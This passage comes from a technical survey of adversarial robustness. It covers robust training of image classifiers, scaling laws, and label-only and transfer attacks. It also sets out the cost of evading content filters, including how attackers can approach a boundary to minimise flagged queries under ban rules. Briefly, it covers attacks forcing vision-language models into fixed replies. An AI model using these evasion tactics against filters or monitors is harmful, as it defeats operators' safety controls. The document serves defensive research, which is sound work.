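The loss of clean accuracy on the original task can also overstate the drawback of robust training for a developer who plans to adapt the network to another task, which is called transfer learning. Salman and colleagues found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) that robust networks, although less accurate on ImageNet, often gave higher accuracy on the new task than standard networks did. Utrera and colleagues reported the same advantage that year, especially when the new task had few examples.

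### Joining an ordinary and a robust network

If one network is better on clean images and another resists attacks, an operator can run both and mix their probabilities:

p(x) = (1 − α) · p_ordinary(x) + α · p_robust(x)

An attacker can be assumed to control the ordinary network completely and make it give all its probability to the wrong class. The mixture still answers correctly if the robust network's lead, m, is large enough:

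α · m > 1 − α

With α = 0.6, the lead must be more than 0.67, but robust networks tend to be underconfident. Suppose that for an attacked image of a cat, the robust network gives "cat" 0.6, "dog" 0.3 and "ship" 0.1, while the ordinary network gives "dog" 1. The mixture then gives "cat" 0.36 and "dog" 0.58, so it misclassifies the image.

Tripling the robust network's logits doesn't change its answer, but it raises "cat" to 0.89 and lowers "dog" to 0.11. The mixture now gives "cat" 0.53 and "dog" 0.47, so the attack fails. If the robust network gets a clean cat picture narrowly wrong, say with 0.5 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", a confident ordinary network can still correct the mistake after the tripling. The method works as long as the robust network is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images.

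MixedNUTS (2024) exploits this difference by rescaling the robust network's logits nonlinearly, without training either network further. Adaptive smoothing, an earlier method from the same group, uses a third network to choose α for each input. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, both from RobustBench. The first column shows a robust network with the same design as the ones used in the mixtures.

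| Data set | Robust network alone | MixedNUTS | Adaptive smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25%, 70.69% | 95.19%, 69.71% | 95.23%, 68.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22%, 42.66% | 83.08%, 41.80% | 85.21%, 38.72% |
| ImageNet | 78.92%, 59.56% | 81.48%, 58.50% | Not listed |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS recovers almost eight points of clean accuracy while losing less than one point of robust accuracy, a better trade-off than any change to the training objective described so far. But the operator has to run two large networks for every input, and part of the gain comes from choosing a strong ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the single transformer of Wu and colleagues has since achieved higher clean and robust accuracy.

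### Attackers without gradients

A perfect white-box test, like a certificate, would put an upper bound on what a boundary-probing attacker could achieve within the same budget. AutoAttack is imperfect, but the accuracy it measures should usually be lower than the model's accuracy against an attacker who sees only labels. Croce and colleagues note that robust networks looked more robust under RayS, a strong label-only attack, than under white-box attacks.

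*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested ImageNet classifiers with 13 attacks that don't use the target's gradients. Many of these attacks craft images on a surrogate network and then try them on the target. One of the strongest, LGV, succeeded on 87.39% of attempts against an ordinary network and 2.17% against an adversarially trained one from 2020. Networks that did well against AutoAttack generally resisted these attacks too, though the most advanced defences added little over simpler ones.

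White-box accuracy doesn't measure how many queries an attacker needs, or how well the model resists an attacker who exceeds the test's limit on image changes because a visible change would work just as well. An attacker who can choose among many images needs only one that works, and a network with 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy still leaves about one in five correctly classified images open to a white-box attack.

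Publishing robust networks also gives attackers better surrogates. BASES, an attack that combines several surrogates with queries to the target, succeeded on 1.26% of attempts against the most robust models when its surrogates were ordinary networks, and on 12.55% when they were robust.

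## Experiments with more data, larger models and human judges

Between 2018 and 2025, clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose together as training sets and networks grew. Robust training may therefore lower clean accuracy largely because data and computation are in short supply. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem, in which robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning, suggests the same.

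### Photographs without labels

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and labelling more by hand is slow. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argued that robust training can use extra images without hand-made labels. A robust network must give the same answer for an image and slightly altered versions of it, and it can learn to do this even when the image's label is a guess.

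The researchers took 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 comes from. They used a classifier to pick the 50,000 most promising pictures for each class and removed any that were close to a test image. They then applied robust self-training, with an ordinary network guessing the labels and TRADES as the robust objective. This reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% accuracy under a tuned PGD attack, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for TRADES without the extra pictures. A later test with AutoAttack lowered the 62.5% to 59.5%.

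Carmon's group also trained an ordinary network on the enlarged set, a comparison that most later work lacks. The ordinary network's clean accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, to 96.4%. The extra pictures cut the gap between ordinary and robust networks from about 11 points to under 7, although the two robust networks differ slightly in design. This suggests that a shortage of data caused a good part of the accuracy loss, though much of the loss remained even with the extra pictures.

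The guessed labels worked almost as well as the true ones. On SVHN, the house-number data set, adding 531,000 images without their labels raised accuracy under attack from 75.3% to 86.0% at a budget of 4/255, and clean accuracy from 94.7% to 97.1%. With the true labels, the figures were 86.4% and 97.5%. The gains diminished quickly on CIFAR-10, where the first 100,000 unlabelled images gave about half the gain of all 500,000.

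### Generated images

The owners of Tiny Images withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced it with pictures from an image generator trained only on the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. An ordinary network again labelled the pictures.

This result is surprising because the generator has no information beyond the original training set. Gowal and colleagues argue that robust training needs varied images that don't merely repeat the originals. They took 10,000 pictures from DDPM, a 2020 diffusion model, and found each one's nearest neighbour among training images, test images and other generated pictures. The neighbour was a training image 29.3% of the time and a test image 29.2% of the time, so the generator was not just copying. With mixup, an older technique that blends pairs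 of training images, the neighbour was a training image 90% of the time. Even very blurry pictures sampled from a simple Gaussian model of each class added 0.9 points of robust accuracy.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used the same method with EDM, a newer diffusion model, and up to 50 million generated images. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack or a slightly stronger combination of attacks.

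| Extra training images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not listed, 54.4% | 85.3%, 57.1% |
| Photographs from Tiny Images | 89.7%, 59.5% | 91.1%, 65.9% |
| 1 million from DDPM | 86.0%, 60.7% | 86.9%, 63.6% |
| 100 million from DDPM | 87.5%, 63.4% | 88.7%, 66.1% |
| 1 million from EDM | 91.1%, 63.4% | Not listed |
| 20 million from EDM | 92.4%, 67.3% | Not listed |
| 50 million from EDM | Not listed | 93.3%, 70.7% |

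Training the smaller network on a million images generated by EDM made it as robust as training it on a hundred million from DDPM, and gave it higher clean accuracy. The training recipes differ in details, but image quality evidently matters a great deal. On the larger network, real photographs gave higher clean accuracy than DDPM images and about the same robust accuracy.

The benefit is less certain on other data. On ImageNet, Gowal's group gained 0.9 points of robust accuracy and almost no clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, 50 million EDM images raised the best result without outside data by 11.7 points on clean images, to 75.2%, and by 8.0 points under attack, to 42.7%. Even so, according to Bunzel, the ten most robust CIFAR-100 networks have an average clean accuracy 21 points below that of the best ordinary network, compared with a gap of about 6 points on CIFAR-10.

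Vision transformers depend even more heavily on generated images. When Wu and colleagues trained a mid-sized one, ViT-B/2, on real CIFAR-10 images alone, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. With nine generated images for every real one, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. Leaving out the real images then lowered accuracy under PGD by only 0.2 points.

### A formula for what scale can buy

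Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked where this improvement ends. In 238 training runs, they varied the size of the network (6 to 316 million weights), the number of generated CIFAR-10 pictures (mostly 5 to 100 million) and the quality of those pictures. They used seven grades of quality, with Fréchet inception distances (FID) from 35.54 for the worst to 1.65 for the best. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images as another network represents them. All the networks were WideResNets trained with the TRADES objective.

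They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images. With N for the number of weights, D for the number of training pictures and F for the FID, it is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + F)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + F)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. The third is a floor that neither can lower, and it rises as the pictures get worse. A straight line converts the loss to accuracy under 40-step PGD, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack:

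accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

Putting numbers into the two formulas gives the following.

| Weights and pictures | FID | Size term | Data term | Floor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million and 100 million | 1.65 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 71% |
| Twice as many of each | 1.65 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 73% |
| Unlimited | 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 84% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

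Doubling both the network and the data takes four times the computation and adds about two points. The 90% ceiling assumes perfect pictures, and it drops to 84% with the best generator in the study.

The formula was useful at the scales where it could be checked. It implied that the previous record holder, trained on 50 million EDM pictures, was too large for its amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third the size on more pictures, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. Their best network had 366 million weights and processed 500 million training examples. Its accuracy was 73.7% under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images.

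Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. By the formula, the most efficient use of that computation would be to train a network of a few trillion weights on tens of trillions of perfect pictures, and accuracy would then be about 89%. They concluded that progress needs better algorithms and network designs, since scale alone is impractical. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), a paper on text models, notes that Debenedetti and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about images in 2023.

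The figure of 10³⁰ operations deserves little trust, because it lies more than nine powers of ten beyond the largest run behind the formula, which used about 2.5 × 10²⁰. The ceiling is somewhat better supported, but it depends on the form of the curve. A second formula in the same study has a floor of 0.52 for perfect pictures, which converts to about 87%. FID is also an imperfect measure of what helps training. In experiments by Gowal's group, the generator StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM (2.57 against 3.15), yet robust accuracy was 2.6 points lower with its pictures.

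### Pictures that fool people too

A ceiling below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from attacked images that are impossible to classify correctly. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later labelled the original versions too.

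The three people did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals, and each did at least 21% worse. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For instance, the attack had given a horse the features of a dog without changing any colour value by more than 8 steps in 255. The rest of the invalid images were too ambiguous to classify.

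If people would label all of the remaining 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set is 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that this is close to the formula's ceiling. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the human figure depends on which images happened to fool one network. The three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, but their results on the originals imply that roughly a third of their mistakes would have happened without any attack. The attack therefore accounts for errors on perhaps 6% or 7% of the test set, rather than 10%.

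Other weaknesses could mean that the study overstates human accuracy. Nobody checked whether people classify the other 7,371 images correctly, and the attack was aimed at the network, so an attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. Three judges from the team that ran the study are also too few to give a reliable percentage. The evidence that invalid images exist is much stronger than the evidence for how many there are. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and others in which small changes made by attacking robust networks also fooled people on larger ImageNet pictures.

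### What this means for the budget

Robust accuracy counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the original label, even when the perturbation has changed what the image shows. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes using only collected images. The human study found images between the classes that are not photographs, and some of them are within 8/255 of a real photograph.

A classifier that keeps its old answer for those pictures is wrong, and training it to do so could reduce its clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues applied their ten-step PGD training attack to one test image of a horse, and the result looked like either a horse or a dog. They call this finding preliminary, and a single example can't show how much of the loss in accuracy comes from such images.

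They propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. Without the 727 invalid images, their network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%. But these images were found by attacking one network. An attack on another network would make different images invalid, so a fair comparison would need new human judgements for each network.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) tested a ViT-B/2 with 95.1% clean accuracy. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 72.0% at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 91.7% at 2/255. Most of the apparent failure of robust training on CIFAR-10 therefore occurs at budgets above 2/255. The human study tested only 8/255, so it can't show at what budget between 2/255 and 8/255 the images start to change class.

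### Results since the forecast

Record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen slowly since 2024, as the formula implied. Wu's larger transformer, ViT-L/2, beat Bartoldson's best network by little more than a point. Tripling the training time of ViT-B/2 added 1.2 points, more than the 0.9 gained by switching to the larger network for the original time. The formula's constants describe WideResNets, so a better design can exceed its predictions without refuting the general pattern.

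Besides training on a diffusion model's pictures, Huang and colleagues train the classifier to imitate the model's internal features. The diffusion model receives a slightly noisy copy of the clean image, the classifier receives the attacked image, and an extra loss term rewards similarity between the two sets of features. Without any generated pictures, this raised a WideResNet-34-10 from 84.6% to 89.2% on clean images and from 55.3% to 57.7% under AutoAttack. With 50 million pictures, the gains on ViT-B/2 shrank to 0.8 and 0.7 points. Some of the accuracy that seemed to require more images can thus be gained by learning better features from the images available.

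Starting from a large pretrained model does not remove the loss of accuracy either. Huang's group took two models from DINOv3, a family of image models pretrained without labels, and made them robust to perturbations of up to 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Training | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 71.9%, 49.4% | 73.8%, 51.6% |
| With imitation of diffusion features | 74.5%, 51.8% | 76.2%, 53.0% |
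| With 4 million generated pictures | 74.4%, 54.3% | 74.7%, 54.9% |
| With both | 76.3%, 56.4% | 76.9%, 55.5% |

Both additions improve clean and robust accuracy, but the results remain well below the 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy of AdvXL, a much larger network trained adversarially during pretraining. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) supports starting adversarial training that early. It reports that brief adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, greatly reduces accuracy on clean inputs. Its own method trains CLIP adversarially from the start of pretraining and preserves the model's ability to handle new tasks.

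The results in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) seem more encouraging about model size. The average attack success rate fell by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in a model's number of weights, largely regardless of how developers trained it. But the tests used random noise, masks laid over the picture, and standard sets of corrupted or stylised images. None of them follows the model's gradient or searches for its decision boundary, so the trend doesn't contradict Bartoldson's forecast.

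Extra computation when the model answers might substitute for some of the extra training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that answer questions about images. The researchers used a PGD attack with a budget of 16/255 to try to force a fixed insulting reply, and measured the attack's loss after 300 steps. A higher loss means the reply is less likely. Telling the model to ignore text in the picture raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 on a model with web-scale adversarial training. The loss hardly changed on a model with light adversarial fine-tuning, and the attack succeeded outright on one with no adversarial training. Each figure averages only two runs, but the pattern suggests that instructions and longer reasoning add to the robustness a model gained in training and can't replace it.

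## Tests by attackers who see only the label

With the same perturbation budget and number of queries, a label-only attack succeeds on far fewer images against an adversarially trained network than against an ordinary one. This protection is incomplete, and newer attacks have reduced it.

An early public test was the Adversarial Vision Challenge at the NeurIPS 2018 conference. Entrants submitted Tiny ImageNet classifiers that returned only a label. The five best entries from the competition's attack track then searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that made each classifier fail. A classifier trained with TRADES, which penalises the largest difference between the classifier's output on an image and on any nearby image, came first among about 2,000 submissions. The mean change needed to fool it was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up.

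The attackers were competing too, so the winner had to withstand methods that its developers had not chosen. But the score only ranks defences against each other, so it doesn't show how much further the boundary was from the images than in an ordinary network. The lead is also modest, since an image would be only about 11% further from the winner's boundary than from the runner-up's.

### Three defended digit classifiers

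Chen and colleagues tried HopSkipJump on three MNIST networks with different defences. They counted an attack as successful if it changed no pixel by more than 0.3, the usual limit for that data set.

| Defence | Queries per image | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 1,000 | 86% |
| Defensive distillation | 50,000 | 99% |
| Region-based classification | 2,000 | 82% |
| Adversarial training | 50,000 | 11.0% |

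For comparison, the median change on an undefended MNIST network was 0.235 after 1,000 queries, so the attack had already fooled the network on more than half of the images within the budget.

Defensive distillation trains a second network to reproduce the output probabilities of the first. It protects mainly by masking gradients, which the HopSkipJump attack never uses. Region-based classification labels many random points around the input and takes a majority vote. This randomness makes the labels near the boundary unreliable, so Chen's group had to use a coarser bisection to keep the attack stable. The attack converged slightly more slowly than usual, but with 10,000 to 50,000 queries it did about as well as BPDA, a white-box attack that gets around masked gradients.

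Adversarial training was the only defense that kept accuracy high. After HopSkipJump had made 50,000 queries per image, the network from Mądry and colleagues was still 87.58% accurate. BIM, a white-box attack closely related to PGD, succeeded on just 7.4% of the images, fewer than HopSkipJump. When a white-box attack does worse than one that sees only the label, that is a warning sign of masked gradients, but BIM was probably just too weak. Chen and colleagues note that the best white-box attacks on the same network had reduced its accuracy to about the same level as HopSkipJump did.

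An attacker with enough queries could therefore do about as much damage through labels alone as with the weights, so the protection came from the training, and hiding the weights added little. Making 50,000 queries is also practical. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, the whole attack on one image would take about 28 minutes.

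### Thirteen attacks on ImageNet networks

MNIST is an unusually easy data set to defend. Djilani and colleagues ran their 13 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 unless they state otherwise. The attackers in these tests have different kinds of access:

- Nine attacks use transfer. They craft the altered image on a surrogate network and never consult the target while doing so.
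- BASES and TREMBA are hybrids, which start from surrogates and use the target's responses to improve the image.
- Square Attack reads the target's scores and uses no surrogate.
- SignFlip sees only labels. It shrinks the change step by step and flips the direction of a few randomly chosen values, from up to down or the reverse, to keep the label wrong.

Eleven of the 13 attacks succeeded on more than 40% of the images against an undefended ResNet-50, but all 13 succeeded on less than 17% against an adversarially trained one. The table shows attack success rates at 4/255 on five robust networks, with AutoAttack, the standard white-box test, for comparison. Square Attack and SignFlip could each make 1,000 queries per image.

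| Attack | Access to the target | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Weights | 50.53% | 43.84% | 42.87% | 25.95% | 25.98% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 20.58% | 16.05% | 15.09% | 8.56% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | Labels | 4.60% | 4.29% | 3.79% | 1.42% | 1.65% |
| TREMBA | Surrogates and queries | 4.06% | 3.56% | 3.22% | 1.47% | 1.25% |
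| LGV | Surrogate only | 2.27% | 2.92% | 2.58% | 1.07% | 1.03% |

The first three networks had plain adversarial training. The last two are much larger, and their developers added pretraining, heavy data augmentation and weight averaging.

Robust training does not fully explain SignFlip's low success rates. SignFlip was one of the two attacks that did not exceed 40% even on the undefended network, so 1,000 queries at this budget are too few for it on many ordinary images as well. The transfer attacks give a clearer comparison, since LGV succeeded on 90.11% of images against the undefended ResNet-50. Square Attack has no dependable baseline because Djilani and colleagues give the same 79% success rate for it in a comparison at 4/255 and as a result at 16/255.

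Attack success depends heavily on the perturbation budget. At 16/255, only SignFlip, Square Attack and TREMBA had success rates above 20% against plain adversarial training.

### Does the white-box score predict the label-only one?

Across the two groups, a developer who picks a network for its high accuracy under AutoAttack will usually also get one that resists label-only attacks. Replacing the adversarially trained ResNet-50 with Swin-L cuts AutoAttack's success rate by about two fifths and that of SignFlip, a label-only attack, by about three fifths.

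The relation disappears among the strongest networks. Djilani and colleagues tested four of them, a smaller and a larger version each of ConvNeXt and Swin. The larger versions did slightly better against AutoAttack, but SignFlip's success rate fell from 1.63% to 1.42% on the larger ConvNeXt and rose from 1.28% to 1.65% on the larger Swin. The four rates differ by less than 0.4 points, or fewer than 20 pictures in 5,000, so the test can hardly rank these networks.

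The white-box figure is also far too pessimistic a forecast for this attacker. AutoAttack succeeded about 10 times as often as SignFlip on the ResNet-50 and nearly 16 times as often on Swin-L. It is unclear how much of that gap would remain with a better label-only attack, or one with 50,000 queries. On MNIST, the gap closed completely.

### Mixtures and surrogates

Of the nine networks, MixedNUTS, which blends the outputs of an ordinary and a robust network, had the lowest AutoAttack success rate in the white-box test, 25.48%. But BASES, using ordinary surrogates, fooled it on 4.77% of images, nearly four times as often as it fooled Swin-L and more often than it fooled even the plain adversarially trained ResNet-50 (2.83%). Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary half of the mixture shares the weaknesses of the ordinary surrogates.

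If so, the disadvantage should vanish when the attacker's surrogates are robust, and it did. With those surrogates, BASES succeeded on 11.77% of images against the mixture, slightly less often than against Swin-L. The mixture is a poor choice mainly against attackers who have only ordinary networks as surrogates.

Robust surrogates raised attack success against robust targets by 6.42 percentage points on average. The success rate of GHOST, a transfer attack that randomly varies its surrogate at each step, rose from 0.53% to 8.16% on Swin-L. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, robust surrogates lowered success by 35 points on average, so the attacker has to guess how the developer trained the target or try both kinds of surrogate. LGV, which retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking, gained almost nothing from a robust one. Djilani's group found that this retraining reduced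 the surrogate's robust accuracy to zero.

These two warnings come from transfer and hybrid attacks. They may well apply to boundary probing too, because Xu and colleagues sped up a label-only attack by taking search directions from surrogate models. However, Xu and colleagues tested their attack on an undefended network.

### Stronger label-only attacks

SignFlip and HopSkipJump are no longer the best label-only attacks. The most effective ℓ∞ change usually moves every colour value up or down by the full amount, so RayS, from 2020, searches only over which values go up and which go down. It starts with every value moved up, reverses the direction of large blocks, keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer, and then repeats this with smaller blocks.

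*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves both parts of this search. Its attack takes the starting pattern from the image's own mix of coarse and fine detail, which uses no queries, and reverses whole runs of identical signs to avoid breaking up the pattern. The table gives success rates with up to 1,000 queries per image, on 200 images each. ADBA is a variant of RayS that compares two candidate patterns at a time.

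| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | Robust WideResNet, ImageNet | Robust WideResNet, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 20.5% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| RayS | 89.5% | 44.5% | 20.5% |
| ADBA | 93.5% | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| Liu and colleagues' attack | 95.5% | 50.5% | 22.5% |

The success rates in the HopSkipJump row are probably too low. Liu's group found a success rate of 21% on the ordinary ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, with a budget of 0.05. When Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-50, the median change after 5,000 queries was 0.017, so well over half of the images should have counted as successes. Part of the apparent improvement from HopSkipJump to RayS therefore comes from how the older attack was run, and RayS is a better starting point for measuring progress.

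The newest attack fooled the robust ImageNet network on 12 more images out of 200 than RayS did, a rise of six percentage points. On CIFAR-10 the rise was two points, or four images. Attacks still succeed about half as often on the robust network as on the ordinary one, though this ratio is rough because the two networks differ in design and may have been attacked with different budgets. This suggests that the advantage of robust training is shrinking slowly, if at all, but a single comparison on 200 images can't settle the trend.

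Most of the recent progress is in speed on ordinary networks. With 50 queries, RayS fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 16.5% of images and the new attack on 51.5%. The new attack may gain less on robust networks partly because its starting pattern is based on the assumption that a network is most sensitive to the kinds of detail that vary most in the picture. For the two colour channels that Liu and colleagues examined, this held strongly on the ordinary ResNet-50, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.96, but on a robust WideResNet-50 the correlations were −0.17 and −0.41. For brightness, the robust network fitted the assumption much better than the ResNet-50, so adversarial training seems to remove only part of what the attacker can guess in advance.

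The 50.5% success rate is still much higher than SignFlip's 4.29%, but the two come from different networks and attacks. If Liu's group used a budget of 0.05 here too, it was also more than three times the 4/255 in the SignFlip test. A developer who reads only one of these success rates could conclude that robust training stops nearly all label-only attacks, or only about half of them.

### Distance and queries are separate protections

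An attack's success rate after 1,000 queries depends on both the distance to the decision boundary, which determines how large a change the attacker has to accept, and the number of queries needed to find that change. Robust training mainly increases the distance.

In the first section's detector example, retraining halved the slope of the score, which doubled a forbidden image's distance from the boundary from 0.10 to 0.20. An attacker who may change the image by at most 0.15 could fool the old detector but can't fool the new one, however many queries they make. An attacker who may change it by 0.50 can fool both, and fooling the new one takes hardly any more queries, because bisecting a line twice as long to the same precision takes one more query. The accuracy of a direction estimated from a batch of labels depends on the size of the batch and the number of dimensions, not on the distance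 to the original image.

Halving all the scores also leaves the error bound for HopSkipJump's estimated direction unchanged, because it halves both the gradient and its rate of change. If robust training makes the boundary smoother, each batch of queries could give the attacker more information than before.

TREMBA's results on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 show the difference in practice, although it is a hybrid attack and not a label-only one.

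| Change to the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard search, budget 4/255 | 3.56% |
| Four times as many search steps, budget 4/255 | 5.24% |
| Standard search, budget 16/255 | 32.67% |

Quadrupling the effort added less than two points, while quadrupling the budget added 29. Label-only attacks seem to reach a similar limit. Liu and colleagues' attack fooled a robust WideResNet-50 on 50.5% of ImageNet pictures after 500 queries. If their other test used the same network, another 500 queries did not raise that rate.

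Other defences act on the queries without changing the distance. One of them, region-based classification, only delayed the attacker on MNIST. Chen and colleagues suggest limiting how many queries a user can make near the boundary, or answering "unknown" when the classifier's confidence is low. With "unknown" answers, the attacker must cross a wider band to reach a useful wrong label, but honest users whose inputs fall within that band also get no answer. This could happen often with adversarially trained networks, which tend to be underconfident.

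### What a blocked query costs the attacker

Counting queries assumes that they all cost the same. For a content filter they don't. A harmless photograph that passes is one upload among millions, while a forbidden one that the filter catches can lead to a warning or a suspended account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore propose to measure an attack by

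cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, and Q_flagged is the number that the classifier puts in the forbidden class. Every query has a base cost of c₀, and each flagged query has an extra cost of c_flagged, which is expected to be much larger than c₀.

They ran existing label-only attacks on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, treating the image's original class as the forbidden one. The table gives the median number of queries an attack needed to reduce the median change to 10 in the ℓ2 norm or 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

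| Norm | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| ℓ2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| ℓ2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| ℓ∞ | RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |

At least half of the queries land on the forbidden side in every case, because the attacks have to test points on both sides of the boundary.

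Operators can make these attacks harder by suspending accounts that submit too many flagged images. Debenedetti and colleagues cite Meta's published rules, which bar an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. If each flagged image counted as a violation, a typical RayS attack on a single picture, with 244 flagged queries, would reach the 30-day limit 24 times. Attackers can open more accounts, but each one takes money and effort.

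Attackers can also approach the boundary from the permitted side in small steps, so that measuring a distance triggers one flag instead of several. With this change, RayS reached a median of 8/255 with 103 to 181 flagged queries in three tests, less than half as many as before but still at least ten times the limit that leads to a 30-day ban. It also needed 2.1 to 3.4 times as many permitted queries. The ℓ2 attacks needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total, and Debenedetti and colleagues consider them likely impractical unless one flagged query is as bad for the attacker as about 1,000 permitted ones.

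Penalising flagged queries pushes attackers towards sending many permitted ones instead, so monitoring for long series of similar inputs is a useful complement to training. Penalties and monitoring don't change the classifier's decision boundary, and an attacker who obtains the weights can ignore both.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers, but robust training should increase the number of flagged queries an attacker needs for each success. An attacker can't tell beforehand which pictures lie too far from the boundary, and failed attempts also use flagged queries. If robust training halves the share of pictures on which an attack succeeds, an attacker who allows the same number of flagged queries for every picture will use about twice as many per success.

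The accuracy lost to robust training makes penalties harder to use, because they are tolerable only if harmless users rarely trigger them. The hypothetical detector from the first section wrongly flags 8% of harmless images, so a user who uploads 100 ordinary photographs can expect eight flags, enough for a one-day ban under a seven-strike rule. If robust training raises the false positive rate further, the operator has to allow more flags before imposing a penalty, which also allows attackers more flagged attempts.

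## Experiments on text, malware and content-safety classifiers

An attacker can alter an image in steps too small to notice, but text has no such steps. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The attacker can swap "good" for "decent" but can't type something 3% of the way from "good" to "bad". A limit on pixel changes, such as 8/255, therefore has no direct equivalent for text. Instead, the altered text must still mean the same to a reader, or an altered program must still do the same thing, and no simple norm measures either.

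Adversarial training also needs altered inputs that keep their labels, but deleting just the word "not" from a film review can reverse its correct label. Developers of text classifiers have mostly tried three alternatives to the method used for images. Some perturb the embeddings instead of the words, some compute bounds that cover a fixed list of word substitutions, and others repeatedly collect inputs that fool the current classifier and retrain on them.

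### Small changes to embeddings

In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) argued that word replacements don't reliably preserve a text's label unless people check them. They instead applied PGD to the embeddings, so the altered input usually doesn't correspond to a real sentence.

Each attack step also yields a gradient for the network's weights with little extra computation. PGD training uses only the gradient from the final altered input, while FreeLB averages the gradients from all the steps and makes one update. FreeLB raised the average score of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018, from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. The larger RoBERTa model gained 0.3 points.

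These are gains on ordinary text, which was FreeLB's purpose. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues describe an attacker who perturbs embeddings as strictly stronger than one who edits text, because the first can reach points that don't correspond to any word. That holds only if the perturbation budget is also large enough to reach the substitute words. If the embeddings of "good" and "decent" are 0.5 apart and the budget is 0.1, training never covers swapping one for the other.

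A different group, Zhu, Liu and colleagues, tested larger attack steps in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* (2025). They trained BERT-base on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. As the steps grew, robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell, and with the largest steps training did not converge. FreeLB tolerated larger steps than PGD, but PGD reached higher robust accuracy.

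A short calculation helps to explain the difference. Over a small step δₜ, the loss rises by about δₜ times the gradient. The attack chooses δₜ as the step size α times the gradient, so the rise is about δₜ²/α, and after k steps

loss on the altered input ≈ clean loss + (1/α) · (δ₁² + … + δₖ²)

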